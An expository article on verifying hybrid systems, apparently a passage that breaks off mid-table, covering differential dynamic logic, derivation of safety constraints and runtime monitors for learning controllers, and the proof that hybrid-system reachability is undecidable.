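# The undecidability of hybrid systems verification and the automatic derivation of safety constraints for learning controllers

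## Hybrid systems, reachability and decidability

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both by discrete jumps, usually caused by software, and by continuous motion, which follows differential equations. Cars, aircraft, trains and robots under computer control are standard examples. Engineers call the physical part, which the software acts on, the plant. Hybrid systems verification is the attempt to prove, and not just check by testing, that such a system never enters a dangerous state. No algorithm can do this for every hybrid system. This limit matters more now that the software is often a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error and follows rules no engineer wrote down.

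A car approaching a stop sign illustrates most of the ideas. The car is at position x and moves with velocity v, and the sign stands at position m. At intervals of at most ε seconds, a computer reads the sensors and sets the acceleration a, either to the maximum A or to −b to brake. Between decisions, the position changes at rate v and the velocity at rate a. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives 0.03 seconds as the default interval in Autoware, an open-source self-driving platform. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time, during which the software cannot change the acceleration.

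*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) includes a model without ε, in which the controller acts at the exact instant the car reaches its last possible braking point. This model is easier to prove safe, but such a controller is difficult or impossible to build because it needs a sensor that measures continuously and reports instantly. The paper's more realistic model uses periodic measurements at most ε apart. Without that bound, the car could travel for any length of time between measurements, and no controller could keep it safe.

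### The car as a formula

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for stating and proving what a hybrid system can or must do. The computer scientist André Platzer developed it, and the main theorem prover for it is KeYmaera X. The logic contains a small programming language, whose programs describe hybrid systems. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds these hybrid programs from six constructs:

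| Notation | Effect | Use in the car |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Assignment: x jumps at once to the value of e | a := −b applies the brakes |
| ?Q | Test: the run goes on if Q is true; otherwise it ends and does not count | Check that there is room to accelerate |
| α ∪ β | Choice: either α or β runs | Brake or accelerate |
| α; β | Sequence: α runs first, then β | Decide, then drive |
| α∗ | Repetition: α runs any number of times, including zero | Decide and drive, over and over |
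| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | Differential equation: x follows it for any length of time, but only while Q is true | Motion between decisions |

A hybrid program deliberately leaves open which side of a choice runs, how often a loop repeats and how long the system follows a differential equation. The model has to allow for every possibility because, for example, nobody knows exactly when the driver in front will brake. Even where an engineer could specify the controller fully, a looser description is easier to reason about and covers many concrete controllers at once.

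Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the stop-sign car as a hybrid program. With names for its parts, it looks like this:

```
init   ≡  v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  A ≥ 0  ∧  b > 0
ctrl   ≡  (a := −b)  ∪  (?ok; a := A)
plant  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}
safe   ≡  x ≤ m
```

The first line describes where the car may start. A car that decelerates at rate b from velocity v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, and the first inequality means that this distance fits in the remaining road. (With v at 20 metres per second and b at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres.) The second line lets the software brake at any decision, but accelerate only if ok is true. Here ok abbreviates an inequality guaranteeing that the car could still stop in time after another ε seconds at full acceleration.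 In the third line, t is a clock that restarts at each decision, and the condition t ≤ ε forces a new decision within ε seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps the braking car from rolling backwards, as it would under the equations alone.

To turn a program into a claim, dL has two operators, the modalities. The formula [α]P is true if P holds after every run of α. The formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. The safety statement for the car uses the first:

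```
init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe
```

In words, if the car starts where its brakes can still stop it before the sign, it will not pass the sign, no matter how many decisions the software makes, which permitted option it chooses each time, or how long the car drives between decisions (up to ε).

Here, "after every run" means the same as "at all times", because the differential equation can stop at any moment and the loop after any round. Every state the car passes through is therefore the last state of some run, so a car that passed the sign halfway through a run and came back would still violate the safety statement. Platzer (2025) makes this point about most hybrid programs in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*. The letters A, b, m and ε stand for arbitrary numbers. A formula is valid if it is true for all values of its variables, so one proof of the safety statement covers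 brakes of any strength and computers of any speed.

Whether the claim is valid depends on the assumptions before the arrow, which are easy to get wrong. Platzer's overview gives the example of a bouncing ball that starts at height H. If the ball has a starting velocity, it can rise above H, directly or after its first bounce, so the claim that it stays between the ground and H is not valid as it stands. It becomes valid with further assumptions, for instance that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that the bounce preserves speed.

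A safety statement can also be true only because the model excludes the unsafe runs. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that should keep a car at or below a set speed. If the model lets the differential equation run only while the speed is within the limit, safety can be proved even for a controller that only accelerates. Writing x ≤ m into the plant of the stop-sign car would have the same effect. Safety is also trivially true if every branch of the controller starts with a test that cannot pass, because the model then has no complete runs. Quesel and colleagues recommend, among other precautions, giving the controller at least one branch without a test. In the stop-sign model, that branch is braking.

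### The car as a diagram

Much of the literature, including most work on decidability, uses hybrid automata in place of programs. A hybrid automaton is a graph whose nodes are modes, each with its own differential equation, and whose edges are jumps from one mode to another. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses a thermostat as its example. In the mode Off, the temperature x falls at rate 0.1x, and in the mode On, it changes at rate 5 − 0.1x. The temperature starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The heater may switch on once the temperature is below 19 and must do so by 18. It may switch off again above 21 and must do so by 22. The stop-sign car would have a mode for accelerating and a mode for braking, with a clock that restarts at each jump.

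Both notations describe the same kind of behaviour. Platzer likens the relationship to the one between regular languages and finite automata, and prefers programs because a proof about a program can be split into proofs about its parts. For example, [α ∪ β]P is equivalent to [α]P ∧ [β]P, so braking and accelerating can be treated as two smaller problems. A diagram is usually easier to understand quickly. It also gives the reachability problem a simple form, which is whether any run of the automaton from a starting state ever enters a given mode. Questions about dangerous positions or speeds fit this form as well. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verification of Hybrid Systems* that one can add a single "bad" mode and a jump into it from every dangerous state. The system is safe if no run reaches that mode.

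In either notation, the usual way to prove safety over an unlimited number of steps is to find an invariant: a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the car, the states with v² ≤ 2b(m − x), from which it can still brake in time, form an invariant. While the car brakes, v² + 2bx changes at rate −2bv + 2bv = 0, so the inequality stays true; while the car accelerates, the test ok ensures this. The condition "not past the sign" is not an invariant, because a car one metre in front of the sign at motorway speed satisfies it but cannot stop in time.

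A proof with an invariant has three parts. The starting states must lie inside the set, one round of deciding and driving must not lead out of it, and every state in the set must be safe. The car passes all of them. Its starting condition contains the inequality, the preceding argument covers one round, and v² ≤ 2b(m − x) can only hold if m − x is not negative. Three finite checks thus replace an endless number of runs. (Henzinger uses "invariant condition" for something else, the condition under which an automaton may remain in a mode. In dL that is the part after the & sign.)

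### What an algorithm can settle

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many possible inputs is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. For example, it is decidable whether a whole number is prime. It is also decidable, though less obviously, whether a statement about real numbers is true, provided the statement contains only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Reachability is decidable for some systems, such as those where every continuous variable is a clock that runs at rate 1 and jumps only reset clocks to zero. This result does not cover systems that track position and velocity, which are not clocks.

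A question is semi-decidable if there is an algorithm that halts on every input for which the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program eventually halts on a given input. Running the program will confirm that it halts if it does, but a program that is still running after a year might halt later or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides the halting problem for all programs and inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts when it finds one. For over three centuries nobody knew whether such a search would ever end. Andrew Wiles's proof showed that it would not, which running the program could never have established.

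A question can be semi-decidable even when its opposite is not. If both are semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because when the two procedures run in parallel, one of them eventually halts. So "this program never halts" is not semi-decidable, since otherwise the halting problem would be decidable.

Reachability and safety are opposites, since a system is unsafe if it can reach a bad state and safe if it cannot. In dL, ⟨α⟩P is equivalent to ¬[α]¬P, meaning that some run of α ends in P exactly when not every run avoids P. A method that decides one question therefore decides the other, because one can swap yes and no. This does not work for a method that only semi-decides one of them. For example, a procedure that examines longer and longer runs of a system and halts when it finds a crash can expose an unsafe system, but on a safe system it searches forever and never establishes safety.

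For an ordinary computer program, a long enough search will find any bad state that the program can reach from a given input, but no general method can confirm that there is none. Hybrid systems are harder to verify because decisions can occur at any real-numbered instant. Even one second of driving allows uncountably many runs, so no search can go through them one by one. Quesel and colleagues note that verification of hybrid systems in general is not even semi-decidable, which is why every tool in the field is a compromise.

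A method is sound if every positive verdict it gives is true. Simulating the car a thousand times and passing it if it never overshoots is not sound, because it could still overshoot on the next run. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement of its language. Either property is easy to get alone, since a system that proves nothing is sound and a system that proves everything is complete. Platzer (2012), in *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems*, regards soundness as indispensable for verification, but adds that it is so difficult for hybrid systems that people often give it up without noticing.

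Completeness does not imply decidability. First-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", has a sound and complete proof system, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1930. A machine can list all the proofs in this system, so every valid formula eventually appears and no invalid one does. But Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is valid. A sound and complete proof system that a machine can run therefore guarantees only that validity is semi-decidable.

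### Controllers that learn

An engineer wrote the controller in the stop-sign model, whereas a learning controller acquires its behaviour through training, usually by reinforcement learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the learner observes the state of its environment, applies an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The learner picks actions by a rule called its policy, which training changes over many rounds to increase the total reward. A car that earns reward for a short trip will learn to drive fast, but whether it also learns to stop depends on what else the reward includes and what happens to the car during training.

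Such a learner tries unsafe actions because it has no other way to find out what they do. In the standard setting, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises, it starts with no knowledge of its environment or task and has to explore to discover which actions are good. If it always took the action that looked best so far, it would get stuck with its first lucky guess, so common algorithms deliberately try others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, covers several ways to do this, such as occasionally picking another action, choosing at random with a preference for promising actions, or adding a reward bonus for actions the learner has seldom tried. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road those seldom-tried actions include accelerating fully ten metres before a stop sign. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues,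 2026) still counts safe exploration among the field's fundamental challenges, one that limits the real-world use of these learners.

Fulton and colleagues consider it hopeless to let a car learn first and then show that it is safe through test driving alone. This would take an unrealistic number of miles, and the testing would have to start again after even a small change to the software. A controller that continues to learn changes constantly. It would also have to avoid accidents during training, and evidence collected afterwards cannot help with that.

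A proof can supply the missing protection in advance because the hybrid program leaves choices open. The safety statement for the car covers every way of choosing between the permitted options, so it holds for any controller that accelerates only when ok is true, including a partly trained neural network. Fulton and colleagues describe how an engineer can derive a monitor from the formula, which checks the current state and rules out actions that the proof does not cover. The learner may brake at any time, may accelerate where the inequality holds, and can learn freely within those limits. A condition like this, on both the current state and a proposed action, is called a state-action constraint.

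The constraint guarantees safety only if the model is accurate. If the brakes are weaker than b, or the software misjudges where the sign is, the constraint will allow unsafe actions. School kinematics is enough to derive the constraint ok by hand for a car on a straight road, but not for an aircraft among other aircraft. For the aircraft, we would like a program to derive the constraint from the model and the safety statement. The program would have to determine from which states the system can still avoid disaster, which is a reachability question.

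## How a reachability statement becomes a constraint on actions

In the stop-sign model, the test ok is a placeholder for an inequality that the software can check from the current position and speed. We can derive this inequality from the safety statement in four steps.

The first step is to guess an invariant. The natural candidate is the condition J that the car can still stop in time, v² ≤ 2b(m − x). Braking preserves J, so only acceleration is left to handle.

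The second step is to require that J remain true if the software chooses to accelerate. Once the car starts to accelerate, the software may be unable to intervene for ε seconds. J must therefore hold throughout that time, including at the end, when the car is faster and closer to the sign.

The third step is to solve the differential equation. After t seconds at acceleration A, the car has speed v + At and position x + vt + At²/2. With these values in place of v and x, J becomes

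```
(v + At)²  ≤  2b(m − x − vt − At²/2)      for every t from 0 to ε
```

The fourth step is algebra. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2tv). Neither A nor v is negative, so the right-hand side grows with t, and the condition is hardest to meet at t = ε. If it holds then, it holds throughout:

```
ok  ≡  2b(m − x)  ≥  v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)
```

This is the test in the model by Fulton and colleagues. The term v² accounts for the braking distance at the current speed, and the rest accounts for the extra distance needed because the controller reacts late.

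### The constraint in numbers

Suppose the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 4, decides every half second, and is travelling at 10 metres per second. The right-hand side is 100 + 6 × 10.5 = 163. Dividing by 2b = 8 gives 20.375, so the car needs at least 20.375 metres of free road ahead of it to be allowed to accelerate. If it brakes at once, it needs only 12.5 metres.

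The motion of the car below confirms the first figure. The car starts exactly 20.375 metres from the sign, accelerates for the full half second and then brakes as hard as it can.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the sign (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20.375 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 15.125 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6.125 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 3.25 | 0 | 0 |

From the second row on, the remaining distance is exactly the braking distance v²/8, so the car has no margin. If it had started 20 metres from the sign, it would have crossed the line at about 1.7 metres per second and stopped 37.5 centimetres past it, even though J is true at 20 metres with margin left over. Between 12.5 and 20.375 metres, the car is safe only because it may do nothing but brake.

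Reducing the reaction time from half a second to Autoware's default interval of 0.03 seconds shrinks the width of this zone from almost 8 metres to about 45 centimetres.

The constraint is also as permissive as it can be. Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, proved this in 2009 for trains, which must slow to a given speed by the end of the track section they may use. With a target speed of zero, their formula is the stop-sign formula. They proved that full braking keeps the train safe exactly when the counterpart of J holds, and that a period of full acceleration preserves that condition exactly when the counterpart of ok holds. Any weaker test would therefore allow some train to accelerate when it could not then brake in time.

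The official specification of the train system did not state these constraints, and a model built from it alone was unsafe. Platzer and Quesel remark that the formula including the reaction time is not obvious from the model and is easy to explain only in retrospect. They used the same method to constrain the track-side computer that sets how far trains may go. If trains have to stop at the end of their permitted section, the computer may extend the section but never shorten it, because it lacks reliable information about where the trains are.

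### The general recipe

Nothing in the method is specific to cars. For any model with the parts init, ctrl, plant and safe, the three checks on a proposed invariant J become three formulas, called proof obligations:

```
init  →  J                     J holds at the start
J     →  safe                  J implies safety
J     →  [ctrl; plant] J       each control cycle preserves J
```

The first two obligations are statements about numbers and contain no program. The third covers only one cycle of the loop, so no obligation contains the loop itself.

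The constraint comes out of the third obligation. The rules of dL split a program at its choices and turn a test into an assumption, which for the car leaves two formulas:

```
J       →  [a := −b] [plant] J
J ∧ ok  →  [a := A] [plant] J
```

The upper formula has no blank to fill in. It expresses that braking is always an acceptable fallback, which is either true or false. The lower formula is valid for any sufficiently strict ok, and the least restrictive choice is the formula on the right-hand side, [a := A][plant]J. In general, the constraint on an action is that [plant]J holds after it, so the software may take the action if J is certain to hold whenever the next decision comes.

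This constraint is correct but awkward to check in a moving car because it contains a differential equation. If the equation has a polynomial solution, the solution can replace it, as in the third step above. The resulting constraint contains only arithmetic, but it must hold at every time t when the next decision might occur, and a computer cannot try infinitely many values of t.

### Quantifier elimination

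Quantifier elimination is an algorithm that rewrites a formula about real numbers into an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". For example, in school algebra, "there is a real number x with x² + px + q = 0" is equivalent to p² ≥ 4q, which can be checked with one short calculation instead of considering infinitely many values of x. The fourth step for the car similarly replaced "for every t from 0 to ε" with a single inequality in x, v and the constants.

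The logician Alfred Tarski proved that quantifiers can be eliminated from every formula in the arithmetic of addition and multiplication over the reals, which is why such statements are decidable. If every variable in a formula is bound by a quantifier, elimination leaves only comparisons between specific numbers, such as 0 < 1, which are easy to check. Given a polynomial J for a system whose differential equations have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can therefore decide whether each of the three proof obligations holds.

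According to Quesel and colleagues, Tarski's original method has non-elementary complexity, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time. Later methods are much faster, but James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved that any method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The function 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, is 256 for n = 3, about four billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Adding one vehicle to a model can therefore make a routine calculation infeasible.

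Many practical formulas are far from the worst case, and how a tool prepares them greatly affects how long elimination takes. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that derives constraints of this kind for several small systems. Existing elimination software often returned long, redundant formulas that slowed down the next elimination. By simplifying formulas between steps, the program solved in 26 seconds a problem that otherwise timed out after 20 minutes. *CESAR* still identifies the doubly exponential complexity of elimination as the limit on what the program can handle.

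Doing the elimination by hand is risky even for the car. A learning controller usually chooses from a range of accelerations, so *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the test with the chosen acceleration a in place of A. This works for full braking, because a + b is then zero and only J remains, but the formula is wrong for gentle braking at very low speed. Suppose b = 4 and ε = 2, and the car is rolling at 1 metre per second, 20 centimetres before the sign. If the controller chooses a = −1, the left-hand side is 1.6 and the right-hand side is 1 + 3 × (−4 + 4) = 1, so the test allows the choice, even though the car needs 50 centimetres to stop at that rate and will overrun the sign.

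The error arises because the solution v + at is negative after two seconds, so in the algebra the car has rolled past the sign and back again. The plant's condition v ≥ 0 rules this out, but the shortcut "check only t = ε" ignores that condition. A correct test needs a separate case, v² ≤ −2a(m − x), for a car that stops before the next decision. Quantifier elimination of the full formula, including the condition on v, handles this case automatically.

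Some differential equations have no polynomial solution. The position of a turning aircraft, for example, involves sines and cosines, which Tarski's theorem does not cover. Quesel and colleagues warn that substituting such solutions leads to formulas in an undecidable theory. Their prover instead uses rates of change. If one quantity starts above another and always grows at least as fast, it stays above, so neither has to be solved for as a function of time. The argument that v² + 2bx stays constant under braking works this way. However, this method requires finding a suitable quantity, which again involves some guessing.

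### From a proved model to a runtime check

The proof covers the controller in the model, but the real car runs a different program, perhaps a neural network. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to generate a check that the program's actions are ones the model allows. Its main example is a water tank. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f into or out of the tank, and the level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The model is safe because it limits the inflow to (m − x)/ε, which cannot overfill the tank before the next decision.

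A useful monitor has to examine each decision before it takes effect. If it only checks whether x ≤ m, the tank has already overflowed by the time the check fails. Monitoring the invariant has the same defect, and for the tank the invariant is the same condition. For the car, a monitor that checked only J would let it accelerate 20 metres before the sign and raise the alarm half a second later, when even full braking could no longer help.

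ModelPlex does this by asking whether the controller in the model could have made the same decision. Let x, v and a be the values before the decision, and x⁺, v⁺ and a⁺ the values after it. The question is then a dL formula:

```
⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺)
```

The safety proof uses the modality for all runs, while the monitor uses the one for some run. A single matching run is enough, because the safety proof already covers every run of the model. The formula is not valid, since it is false for forbidden actions, and so an attempt to prove it must get stuck. ModelPlex makes use of this. It applies the rules of dL until the program is gone, and whatever arithmetic remains unproved becomes the monitor. For the car, the result is:

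```
x⁺ = x  ∧  v⁺ = v  ∧  ( a⁺ = −b  ∨  (a⁺ = A  ∧  2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)) )
```

In words, a decision may not itself change the position or speed, and it must either brake or, if there is enough room, accelerate. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* treats such a controller monitor as a function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns true or false. A learner can therefore use it as a state-action constraint both during and after training.

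All the slow reasoning takes place before the car drives off. Deciding whether an arithmetic formula is valid can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. To guard against rounding errors, Mitsch and Platzer represent each number by an interval that is certain to contain it, and accept an action only if the inequality holds for all values in the intervals. This makes the monitor slightly too strict, and simplifications during the derivation can have the same effect. Some monitors therefore reject safe actions, but the proof covers every action they accept.

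A controller monitor cannot detect that the model's physics is wrong, so ModelPlex derives a model monitor, which compares successive measurements with the differential equations. If the car has accelerated for t seconds, its speed should have risen by At. If the brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared when the model assumes 4, then after half a second of braking from 11 metres per second the car will be travelling at 9.5 instead of 9, and the monitor will report a mismatch. If the car had already used up its whole margin, the report comes too late, and the car will overshoot the sign by about 5 metres whatever the software does next.

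Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which runs before each action and rejects it if a deviation within a stated bound could break the invariant before the next decision. No monitor can give a guarantee against unbounded deviations. An engineer who expects permanently weak brakes should put the lower figure into the model. With b = 3, the car then needs 25.4 metres before it may accelerate.

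Errors can also arise between the monitor's formula and the machine code that evaluates it. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed this gap in *VeriPhy* with a chain of three theorem provers that leads from the verified model to an executable controller, which they tested on ordinary robotics hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the physical world behaves as modelled, which the monitors check while the system runs.

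### Control envelopes

Permission to brake at any time and permission to accelerate when ok is true together form a control envelope. A control envelope is a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state, so that every controller obeying it is safe. Kabra and colleagues also require the rule to allow at least one action in every state that satisfies the invariant. Otherwise a controller could obey the rule and still reach a state where no action is allowed.

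The same system has many envelopes. A cautious engineer might replace J with v² ≤ b(m − x), so that the car could always stop within half the remaining distance. This condition also passes the three proof obligations, with a stricter test. At 10 metres per second the car would then need 35.5 metres before it could accelerate, instead of 20.375. The rule is safe, but it forbids many harmless actions, and a learner confined to it can never find out whether they are any good.

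The best envelope is built on the largest invariant, which is the set of all states from which some way of choosing actions keeps the system safe forever. In every state of an invariant, some action keeps the system inside it. The same is true of any union of invariants, because the controller can use the action for whichever invariant contains the current state. A largest invariant therefore always exists, namely the union of all of them. The best envelope allows an action exactly when the action is sure to keep the system in this set until the next decision.

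Kabra and colleagues express the largest set as a formula of differential game logic, an extension of dL with two players. One player, the controller, picks the actions. The other decides how long the plant runs each time and when the game ends, and wins if the final state is unsafe. The largest set consists of the states from which the controller can always win. For the stop-sign car, this set is J. Outside J, even full braking cannot keep the car from passing the sign, and accelerating cannot help because it leaves the car faster and closer to the sign.

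### Where the human guess comes in

For the car, every step after the first was mechanical. Given J, a program can write down the three obligations, split the third, substitute the solution of the differential equation and eliminate the quantifiers. A person supplied the model, the list of actions and J. Kabra and colleagues observe that engineers are good at supplying the model and the actions, but that finding the exact conditions for safe control takes insight and most initial designs are wrong.

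Even J was only partly a guess. Platzer and Quesel supplied the idea that braking is the right fallback, then derived the formula by calculating when a train that only brakes stays safe. KeYmaera can also search for an invariant if the user provides none, but it does not always find one.

Finding an invariant for a harder system takes more ingenuity. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a train on a track whose slope is unknown but changes gradually and has a known maximum effect. Assuming the worst slope everywhere gives a safe but very long stopping distance. The invariant uses this distance to limit how much the slope ahead can differ from the slope at the train's current position. That limit gives a better estimate of the braking power, and so a shorter stopping distance. Experts had to devise this two-stage argument, though a prover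 can check it.

Such ideas are still needed with the game formula for the largest set, because the formula contains a loop. Unrolling the loop once gives the states from which the car can stay safe for one decision, unrolling it twice gives those for two decisions, and in general the unrolling never ends. For the train, the loop can be removed because braking repeatedly is the same as braking once for a long time. When no such simplification is known, the formula defines the largest envelope exactly but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

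## Why no algorithm decides reachability for hybrid systems

The loop that keeps a program from computing the largest envelope also prevents any algorithm from deciding reachability for every hybrid system. The proof translates each computer program into a hybrid system that reaches a particular mode exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) showed that the translation needs only a few clocks and one variable that runs at two different speeds.

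### Two-counter machines

It is easiest to start from a computer that has almost no parts but still has an undecidable halting problem. A two-counter machine has a finite program and two counters, C and D, which hold whole numbers of any size and start at zero. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (a counter at zero stays there), go to another line if a counter is not zero, or halt. Mitra, in *Reachability analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and leaves the result in D:

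```
1  add 1 to C
2  add 1 to C
3  add 1 to D
4  add 1 to D
5  add 1 to D
6  subtract 1 from C
7  if C is not 0, go to line 3
8  halt
```

Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm decides which counter machines halt, because they can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine's tape of zeros and ones can be represented by two binary numbers, one for the tape to the left of the current square and one for the tape to the right. A step along the tape roughly doubles one number and halves the other. A counter machine can double a number with a loop that repeatedly takes 1 from its counter and adds 2 to a spare one, and it can halve a number in a similar way. Three counters are therefore enough, two for the numbers and one spare.

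Two counters are also enough, because a machine can store three values i, j and k in one counter as the single number 2ⁱ3ʲ5ᵏ and use the other for working space. Adding 1 to j means multiplying by 3, and j is zero if the number is not divisible by 3. Such a machine is very slow, but that doesn't affect whether it halts.

### A counter inside a clock

A hybrid automaton has no counters of unlimited size, but it has real-valued variables, and there are infinitely many real numbers even between 0 and 1. The automaton stores the counter value n as 2⁻ⁿ, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 1/2, 2 becomes 1/4, and so on. Adding 1 to the counter halves the stored number, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the counter is zero exactly when the stored number is 1. (Henzinger and colleagues use twice these numbers, which changes nothing essential.)

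The automaton has a few modes for each line of the program and four variables. Three of them, a, c and d, are clocks that always run at rate 1. c and d hold the two counters, and a keeps time. The fourth variable, z, runs at rate 1 in some modes and at rate 2 in others. A jump can compare a variable with a constant and can reset it to zero, but it cannot do arithmetic, so the halving and doubling have to happen as the variables change between jumps.

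A clock always advances, so the automaton needs a way to keep a stored number unchanged. It works in rounds of 2 seconds and ends each round with a jump that resets a. Another jump resets c whenever c reaches 2. If c starts the round at x, it reaches 2 after 2 − x seconds, restarts from zero and runs for the remaining x seconds, so it ends the round at x. The clock d keeps its value in the same way.

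Halving x takes two rounds:

- In round one, z runs at rate 1, and the jump that resets c also resets z. Both then run for x seconds, so z ends the round as a copy of c.
- In round two, z runs at rate 2, and c restarts when z reaches 4 instead of when c reaches 2. Since z has 4 − x left to cover, this happens after 2 − x/2 seconds. That leaves c with x/2 seconds to run, so it ends the round at x/2.

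Doubling uses the two rates in the opposite order. The variable z runs at rate 2 in round one and ends that round at 2x. It then runs at rate 1 in round two, reaching 2 after 2 − 2x seconds, and c ends the round at 2x.

The table shows the values just after each event in line 2 of the program, which raises C from 1 to 2 while D stays at 0.

| Time (s) | Event | a | c | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
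| 0 | Round one starts, z at rate 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | any |
| 1 | d reaches 2 and restarts | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | any |
| 1.5 | c reaches 2; c and z restart | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Round two starts, z at rate 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | d reaches 2 and restarts | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3.75 | z reaches 4; c and z restart | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | Round two ends | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

In each mode, time can pass only until the relevant variable reaches its limit, and the jump is possible only at that limit, so every reset happens exactly on time.

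The zero test is easier. Between rounds, one jump is possible if c = 1 and another if c < 1, and they lead to different lines of the program. A subtraction begins with this test and does nothing if the counter is already at zero. The whole multiplication takes 40 seconds:

| Time (s) | Lines completed | C | D | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
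| 20 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 24 | 6, then 7: c < 1, back to line 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 36 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/64 |
| 40 | 6, then 7: c = 1, on to line 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1/64 |

At the start, c = 2⁻ᶜ and d = 2⁻ᴰ, where C and D are the counters. Each instruction preserves both equations and leads to the mode for the correct next line, so the automaton reaches the "halt" mode if and only if the machine halts. A computer can translate any program into its automaton. An algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid automata would therefore decide halting for all two-counter machines, which contradicts Minsky's theorem.

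If the mode for "halt" is the bad mode, the system is safe only if it never reaches that mode. For automata as simple as this one, a computer can calculate exactly which states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on, so reachability is semi-decidable. Since reachability is undecidable, safety cannot also be semi-decidable, and no procedure, however slow, eventually confirms the safety of every safe system. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out the same asymmetry in planning software, where a planner's failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists.

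### What the proof depends on

The variables in the construction never exceed 5, so limiting their range would not restore decidability. Henzinger and colleagues stress that the encoding exploits the density of the real numbers and not their infinite extent. It does require unlimited precision. After 50 additions the stored number is below 10⁻¹⁵, which means that c restarts less than a femtosecond before the end of the round. (The same encoding works inside a neural network that feeds its output back into itself, again only with unlimited precision.)

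It also requires exact comparisons, though more for the resets than for the zero test. The stored numbers are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the test could just as well check whether c exceeds 3/4. But an error in the timing of a reset doubles with every later subtraction. Suppose that C is 20, so that c stores roughly a millionth, and that c restarts a millionth of a second too early. After 19 subtractions C is 1 and c should be 0.5, but it is 1.02, so the test gives zero one step too soon.

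No physical device is accurate enough to run this automaton for long, but allowing for small errors in the model does not necessarily make reachability decidable. *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000) proves that reachability stays undecidable for one class of automata that make no exact comparisons.

The last requirement is unlimited time. An addition or subtraction takes 4 seconds, so a one-hour run has room for only 900 of them and can be simulated to the end. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves more generally that, with a time limit, reachability is decidable for all automata whose variables run at constant rates, or at rates within constant intervals, as long as no rate is negative and jumps compare variables only with constants. Such an automaton can reach any state reachable within the limit in a bounded number of jumps, which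 leaves finitely many sequences of jumps to check. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

With both positive and negative rates, reachability is undecidable even under a time limit. The time limit does not bound the number of steps in a computation, because a hybrid system can make infinitely many jumps in a finite time. For example, an idealised ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at every bounce makes infinitely many bounces, at ever shorter intervals, before it stops.

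### Clocks and stopwatches

A theorem about all hybrid systems leaves open whether some useful class escapes it. Researchers have mapped the boundary in some detail:

| System | Reachability |
|---|---|
| Clocks only (timed automata) | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
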